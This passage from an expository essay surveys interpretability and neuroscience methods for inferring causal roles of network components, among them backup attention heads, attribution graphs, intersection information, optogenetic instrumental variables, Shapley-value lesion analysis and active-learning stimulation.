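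Freezing provides a test that doesn't depend on the labels. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze different groups of eight heads at their intact values. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90. Freezing a random eight lowered it by 0.27, with a large spread. So the selected heads help preserve the answer, as C does when A is missing.

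The score can still miss the heads in the dose account that oppose the right answer less once the name movers are removed. If such a head lowers the right answer's logit by 1 in the intact model but by only 0.3 without the name movers, its score is negative because its effect has shrunk. Freezing the head would reveal its role, because it would keep lowering the logit by 1.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the selected heads improved the description of the circuit. They measured *incompleteness* as the difference between how much the full model and the circuit respond to losing the name movers. Adding the top eight heads reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Choosing heads only by the size of their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, but these heads matched the documented backups less well. Removing them had an effect on the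 logit difference that was 1.71 away from that of removing the backups, compared with 0.99 for the heads chosen by growth and 1.24 for a random set. A circuit can therefore reproduce the full model's response without containing the right heads, and even the heads chosen by growth did not match the backups very closely.

The method also requires the analyst to supply the primary set. If the analyst named B in the small network, C would score 0, because removing B doesn't release it. If A had two silent backups, each able to replace it completely, removing A and then either backup would leave Y unchanged, so both backups would score 0. The analyst would have to remove candidates in groups to find them.

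The evidence is weaker outside the IOI backups. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the score's rank correlation with the harm done by freezing each candidate was positive in 11, but the average was only 0.123. In eight other language models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeated text always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next induction heads on the list in only five.

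### Attribution graphs

Path patching and conditional co-ablation test components that the researcher has chosen. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead builds an *attribution graph* from a recording of one run to propose which components influence which.

The researchers first train a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers but replaces the MLP layers with millions of features. Only a few features are active on any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement gave the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, all of which the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

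For a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, as fixed *error* terms, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation. The adjusted model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a plain sum. What feature s contributes to feature t is

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

These influences are the graph's edges. The researchers keep the ones that matter most for the answer, group similar features and label the groups by what activates them or what they promote. Evidence that the graph is right has to come from changing features in the original model and checking whether later features respond as the graph predicts. The exact match isn't evidence, because the error terms guarantee it.

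One prompt asked for the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. The graph had separate routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to "DAG". Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial, as expected.

Ameisen and colleagues also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model they described as a frontier model at the time. For 36 + 59, the graph contained one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the later last-digit features but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the size estimate but spared the last digit. This is a double dissociation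 inside one model, and reading the intermediate features makes it more informative than the answers alone. The exact wrong answers are harder to interpret. The 8 in 98 could come from adding 9 to itself, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of ablating the earlier one. The graph is therefore useful for predicting which features will respond, though not reliably for every pair.

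The researchers also made the same change in the whole adjusted replacement model and in the original, then compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a predicted effect on a nearby feature is more credible than an effect on a feature many layers away.

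Several choices made the tests on individual prompts easier to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, and they chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In the acronym and addition examples, they set features to the negative of their original values, although features are never negative without intervention. They also froze attention patterns at their original values, as they had when building the graph, so the tests can't show whether changing a feature would normally alter the answer by redirecting attention.

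A graph that leaves out the causes of attention can miss the most interesting part of a computation. For "Aunt Sally … Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the later one, but not that the model attended to the earlier one because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of features and add these explanations to the graphs. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

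The graph also can't show where its error terms come from. In the largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%. When the researchers gave the model a scrambled request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why it refused.

The replacement can also produce the right activations through different steps from the original. One feature that writes to many layers may replace a chain of similar features that activate one another in turn, which makes the graph simpler but can hide real steps. In one example, a more detailed replacement showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, while the version with cross-layer features did not.

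Finally, the graphs normally include only active features, so a graph of the small network with x at 1 would omit C. Inactive features can matter even without an intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to know what kept those features off. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They also suggest ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that switch on. In the small network, ablating A would reveal C.

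## Combining observation and intervention in one causal estimate

Researchers build an attribution graph starting from a recording, then check it with interventions. Other methods combine observational and interventional data in a single calculation.

### Information that the choice uses

A neural signal can carry information about a stimulus and influence an animal's choice without helping the animal choose correctly. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) therefore propose looking for *intersection information*, the part of the signal that carries information about the stimulus and also informs the choice.

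In their example, an animal has to go left when it sees green and right when it sees blue. Two neurons both fire their first spike earlier for green, so the sum of the two spike times reveals the colour. But suppose the areas that read these neurons don't know when the colour appeared. They can't tell an early spike from a late one, only which neuron fired first, so the choice depends on the difference between the two times. Here are some invented times in milliseconds, for four equally common kinds of trial:

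| Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 14 | 24 | −4 | Left (right answer) |
| Green | 14 | 10 | 24 | +4 | Right (wrong) |
| Blue | 20 | 24 | 44 | −4 | Left (wrong) |
| Blue | 24 | 20 | 44 | +4 | Right (right answer) |

The two spike times together predict both the colour and the choice perfectly, yet the animal is correct only half the time. A researcher who measured information about colour and information about choice separately might conclude that these neurons guide the animal in the task.

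The simplest measure of intersection information is the proportion of trials on which a decoder reads the stimulus correctly from the neurons and the animal also chooses correctly. The researcher compares this with the proportion expected if the two were unrelated, which is the product of their success rates. Here both proportions are ½, so there is no intersection information. If the decoder and the animal were each right on 80% of trials, the expected proportion would be 64%, but the observed proportion would be 80% if they always made their mistakes on the same trials. The comparison is uninformative if neither ever makes a mistake, because both proportions are then 100%.

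More recent studies measure intersection information in bits. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* measures it as the smaller of two quantities: the information about the choice that the stimulus and the neural response share, and the information about the stimulus that the choice and the response share. *MINT*, a software toolbox, applies such a measure to auditory cortex neurons in mice telling tones apart.

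In the small network, with x as the stimulus and Y as the choice, A and B would each score one bit and C would score zero. B has all the information that the choice uses, but the choice gets it from A, and intervention is needed to show this. Panzeri and colleagues propose setting the neural signal to values chosen by the experimenter, decoding a stimulus from each value with the rule learned from recordings, and checking whether the animal's choice matches the decoded stimulus. If x stays at 0 while the experimenter sets A to 0 or 1 at random, Y always matches A. If the experimenter sets B this way instead, Y matches B only half the time, as expected by chance.

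Intervention alone would not be enough either. Animals can learn to report artificial patterns of activity, which shows what the rest of the brain can read, but not what it does read during ordinary perception. Panzeri and colleagues therefore recommend weighting the result for each imposed pattern by how often that pattern occurs naturally with each stimulus. This guards against exaggerating the importance of rare patterns, but it can also discard the trials needed to distinguish A from B. A and B always equal x in normal operation, so all of those trials would get a weight of zero. Weighting by how often each value occurs across all stimuli would avoid this.

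In an experiment described by Panzeri and colleagues, O'Connor and colleagues (2013) used both recording and stimulation to study how mice locate a pole with their whiskers. In the recordings, both the rate and the timing of spikes in the somatosensory cortex predicted the pole's position and the mouse's choice. The researchers then used light to drive neurons there when no pole was within reach. Extra spikes made the mice report a pole, but timing the spikes to match the whiskers' movement had no further effect. Mice therefore seem to rely on the rate rather than the timing in this task.

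If imposing a pattern of spike timing on neurons doesn't change behaviour, this is weak evidence against a role for timing unless the pattern resembles the natural one. Zuo and colleagues (2015) recorded from rats telling textures apart and found that spike timing carried more intersection information than spike count. The timing also differed greatly, even between neighbouring neurons. Light that drives all the neurons together could not reproduce these differences, so its failure to change the rats' choices would be little evidence about whether they use timing.

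### Random stimulation as an instrument

A pulse of light usually makes a spike more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Economists face a similar problem when they can encourage people to take a treatment but can't force them. One of their solutions is to use an *instrumental variable*, which changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome. Like the natural experiments described earlier, this method uses variation that comes from outside the system.

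Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, apply the idea to a pair of neurons. Let X be 1 if the first neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, let Y be the same for the second, and let U stand for everything else that affects the second neuron:

Y = βX + U

Shared input makes X correlate with U, so simply comparing Y with X gives the wrong β. If Z is 1 when a randomly timed pulse of light reaches the first neuron and 0 otherwise, then

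β = (average Y with light − average Y without) / (average X with light − average X without)

Suppose light raises the first neuron's chance of firing from 0.2 to 0.3, and the second neuron's chance then rises from 0.40 to 0.42. The estimated effect of a spike in the first neuron is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. Without dividing by 0.1, the researcher would underestimate this effect tenfold, because 0.02 is only the effect of raising the chance of a spike by 0.1.

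The estimate needs three main assumptions:

- *Relevance:* the light changes how often the first neuron fires.
- *Exclusion:* the light affects the second neuron only through the first.
- *Independence:* nothing influences both the light and the second neuron.

Random timing ensures independence but not exclusion. The causal estimate also requires another assumption, for example that the effect is the same in every case, or that the light never makes the first neuron less likely to fire.

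The small network shows why this last assumption matters. Let x be 0 or 1 equally often. Light that always switches A on raises the average of A from ½ to 1 and the average of Y from ½ to 1, so the estimate is 1. Light that always switches A off lowers the average of A to 0 but leaves the average of Y at ½, because C takes over, so the estimate is 0. Each estimate is correct, but only for the trials on which that light changed A, which are those where x is 0 for the first light and those where x is 1 for the second.

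Exclusion usually fails when light reaches several neurons at once. Suppose the light excites neurons P and Q, but only Q connects to a third neuron, R. If the light raises P's firing from 0.2 to 0.3 and, through Q, raises R's from 0.40 to 0.42, the formula estimates P's effect on R as 0.2, although the true effect is zero.

Lepperød and colleagues get round this by using a different instrument. For a few milliseconds after a spike, a neuron is *refractory*, meaning that it can't fire again however strong the stimulus. A pulse that arrives just after P has fired will therefore fail to excite P but may still excite Q. If P influences R, then R should respond less to those pulses than to others:

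β = (average Y when P is not refractory − average Y when it is) / (average X when P is not refractory)

The instrument is now the moment of P's last spike relative to the light. This is only roughly random. P is more likely to have just fired when the whole network is busy, and R is then more active too, which pushes the estimate below its true value. To correct for this, the researchers subtract R's activity in the window just before the one they measure. (P's earlier spike could also affect R directly, so exclusion holds only if that effect has faded by the time of the measurement.)

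The researchers tested the method on simulated networks whose connections they knew. In a network like P, Q and R, ordinary regression and cross-correlation both found a false connection from P to R. The refractory estimate of that connection was slightly negative, and the correction brought it close to zero. In networks of 200 neurons where the light reached five, the corrected method usually made smaller errors than the simpler methods, but its errors grew when the neurons shared more excitatory input or when the light reached more of them.

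The method also needs about a million pulses for its estimates to settle. That would take about 14 hours of continuous stimulation at one pulse every 50 milliseconds, the average rate in some of the simulations. Lepperød and colleagues think the method suits small or sparsely connected circuits, or experiments that stimulate only a few neurons, better than the densely stimulated cortex of a living mammal. All-optical methods aim light at chosen neurons and so stimulate fewer unintended ones, although some of the light still reaches the wrong cells.

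Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of data needed. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using optogenetic stimulation as an instrument in the fly and taking the fly's wiring diagram as a first guess about which neurons affect which. In a simulation of the whole brain, the instrument alone gave the right answer but very slowly, because each neuron could affect so many others. Adding the wiring diagram made the estimate orders of magnitude more efficient, to the extent that the diagram was correct. Enough data would eventually correct a wrong guess, but this could take a long time. In the worm, where researchers have measured both the wiring and the neurons' influence on each other, the wiring predicted that influence poorly.

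### Sharing the credit over many ablations

An instrument measures a component's effect in whatever states the network is in. Another approach is to ablate components in combination, which puts the network into many different states, and average a component's effect over all of them. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether lesions made one at a time were adequate even for simple networks. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed a method based on the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

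Let N be the set of all n components, and let v(S) be the network's performance when only the components in the set S are intact. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is what i adds to a particular set. The first is the chance that exactly the components in S come before i when all n are put in random order. So the Shapley value is what a component adds on average if the network is assembled one component at a time, in random order.

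For the small network with x at 1 and Y as its performance, the possible cases are:

| Components left intact | Y |
|---|---|
| None, or B alone | 0 |
| A, with or without B | 1 |
| C, with or without B | 1 |
| A and C, with or without B | 1 |

Whichever of A and C comes first raises Y from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets ½. B never adds anything, so it gets 0. The three values sum to 1, the output of the intact network. In general, the values sum to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every component removed.

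C gets half the credit although it is silent in the intact network, because half of the orders add C before A, and C then supplies the output. The table would look the same if A and C were swapped, so no method that uses only these results could rank one above the other. The Shapley value measures how much the network would lose, on average over all states of damage, if it also lost a given component. This is useful for judging how robust a network is or which parts to protect. It doesn't measure what a component supplies in the intact network, which is 1 for A and 0 for C.

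### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared the method with single ablations in the small game-playing network mentioned earlier. The intact network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. The number of combinations doubles with every added component, so they estimated each Shapley value from 1,000 random orderings of the components.

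When single neurons were silenced, two input neurons seemed to matter most, and silencing a neuron labelled 0 made little difference. But when single connections were cut, the most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself. Silencing neuron 0 did less harm even though it removes that connection and the neuron's ten others. One possible reason is that without this feedback neuron 0 sends misleading signals, which do more harm than sending no signals.

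Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first and attributed most of its importance to the same connection. It also gave neuron −4 a negative value and attributed its harmful influence to its connection to neuron 0. Removing neuron −4 alone had not improved the score, though removing either of two other neurons had.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single ablations gave biased results. Single ablations clearly missed something about neuron 0, but a difference between two rankings doesn't by itself show that one is wrong, because they measure different things. For A in the small network, for example, a single ablation gives 0, the Shapley value is ½ and the direct effect is 1.

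A Shapley value near zero is also ambiguous. A component that never does anything gets exactly zero, but so does one that helps in half of the orders and does equal harm in the other half. Such reversals occur in brains. In the *Sprague effect*, which Fakhar and Hilgetag describe, one lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere partly or completely restores it. They therefore also examined pairs of components and found a few in which removing one restored performance that the loss of the other had disrupted. The value also does not show *when* a component contributes. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares it to giving each player in an orchestra a single mark for the whole piece.

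Exact calculation is practical for a handful of components. *Characterizing dynamic functional connectivity subnetwork contributions in narrative classification with Shapley values* divides the brain into seven subnetworks, which gives only 128 combinations, and calculates how much each subnetwork contributes to a classifier's accuracy. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would give more than 10⁴³ combinations. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a related shortcut and ablates 75% of a model's heads at a time, so that a head's backups are often missing too. When heads were ranked by ablating more than half of them at a time, fewer top-ranked heads were needed to reproduce the model's behaviour than when they were ranked by smaller ablations. But removing three-quarters of the heads changes the model greatly, so a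 head that is important in the ablated model may be a minor one in the intact model.

### Choosing the next stimulation

Experimenters can run only a limited number of trials in a living brain, because each one takes time and too much light heats and damages tissue. They usually decide in advance which neurons to stimulate. With *active learning*, they instead fit a model to the responses so far and use it to choose the stimulation that should be most informative next.

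Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics*, used recordings from the mouse motor cortex, each covering 500 to 700 neurons and about 2,000 trials. In each trial, light excited one of 100 groups of 10 to 20 neurons. The researchers summarised the neurons' influence on each other in a matrix H. If u lists how strongly the light drives each neuron, the product Hu gives the total response of every neuron.

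For 663 neurons, the table H has about 440,000 entries. But the activity varied mainly along a few dozen dimensions, and models limited to 35 dimensions of interaction predicted the responses almost as well as models without this limit. With the limit, H has only about 45,000 free values. Having so few dimensions of interaction also means that many patterns of stimulation would produce almost no response in other neurons, so testing them would waste trials.

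The method aims half of the stimulations at the patterns to which the current estimate of H predicts a response. It spreads the other half evenly over all patterns, in case the estimate is wrong, then updates the estimate and repeats the process. In simulations fitted to the recordings, this reached a given accuracy with as few as half the trials that random stimulation needed. The researchers also let the method choose the order in which it used the real trials, which again reduced the number needed by up to half, though in some cases there was no reduction. Because the trials were already complete, the method could choose only among the 100 groups that the experimenters had stimulated. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect larger reductions in a live experiment, but they did not run one.

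A newer method also uses recordings made before any stimulation. Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps*, estimate the probability that stimulating one target makes a given neuron respond. After s responses in n trials, the estimate is

θ = (1 + s) / (2 + n)

and the method scores how unsettled it is by

(1 − 2|θ − ½|) × (variance of the estimate)

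The method adds up these scores over all the responding neurons and stimulates the target with the highest total. After 5 responses in 10 trials, θ is 0.5 and the score is about 0.019. After no responses in 10 trials, θ is 0.08 and the score is about 0.001, so the method would test the first case next. It also uses each target's spontaneous activity and responses to moving images to predict how uncertain the target's effects will be, and adjusts the target's total using that prediction.

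Morra and colleagues tested this on three zebrafish larvae, using 21 combinations of five targets with 12 trials each. With 5% of the trials, a version of the method came closer to the map from all the trials than the alternatives they tried, and it did worse without the prediction from earlier recordings. But 5% of 252 trials is about 13, fewer than the number of combinations, so the method must have filled in much of the map from its assumptions. The full map used for comparison is itself an estimate from 12 trials per combination. They ran the method on finished experiments and assumed that each stimulation excited its target, whereas fewer than a third did so in the hippocampus experiment of Bocchio and colleagues.

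The equipment for choosing stimulation targets during an experiment already exists. *A software platform for real-time and adaptive neuroscience experiments* describes an experiment on zebrafish larvae in which software worked out which directions of motion each neuron preferred and then chose neurons to stimulate, all in one session. In *NeuroART*, Bowen, De Zoysa and colleagues (2024) rank neurons during imaging by how many others each one correlates with, although the team demonstrated stimulation only in cultured cells. Both methods favour neurons that are active in the recording, so a silent backup like C would be among the last chosen.

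### A combined procedure

These methods suggest a way to work out a component's causal role in five steps. Each step rests on an assumption that can fail:

1. *Record the network during the behaviour.* In the small network, A, B and Y follow x, and C stays at 0. This assumes that the recording covers the inputs and states in which the component matters.
2. *Choose candidates.* Intersection information selects A and B, and active learning can decide which to test first. This assumes that a component which contributes also varies with the task. A permissive component doesn't, so researchers who suspect one have to add it themselves.
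3. *Intervene at random times, using values from the component's normal range.* A turns out to affect Y, and B doesn't. This assumes that the intervention directly changes only its target, and that an unusual combination of normal values doesn't open a hidden pathway.
4. *Read the other components during the intervention.* C rises when A falls, while nothing responds to B. This assumes that the recording includes the components that respond and is fast enough to catch them.
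5. *Repeat the intervention with the responders frozen or removed.* With C frozen at 0, silencing A lowers Y from 1 to 0. This assumes that the frozen values are the ones the components have in normal operation, and that holding them there doesn't itself distort the computation. If other components respond in turn, the researcher has to freeze those too.

Freezing and removal can lead to different conclusions in the last step. Experimenters can seldom freeze neurons, so in a brain they would probably silence A and C separately and then together. The results would show that the network needs at least one of them, but not which normally produces the behaviour and which is the backup. The recording from the first step distinguishes them, because A was active and C silent while the undisturbed network produced the behaviour.
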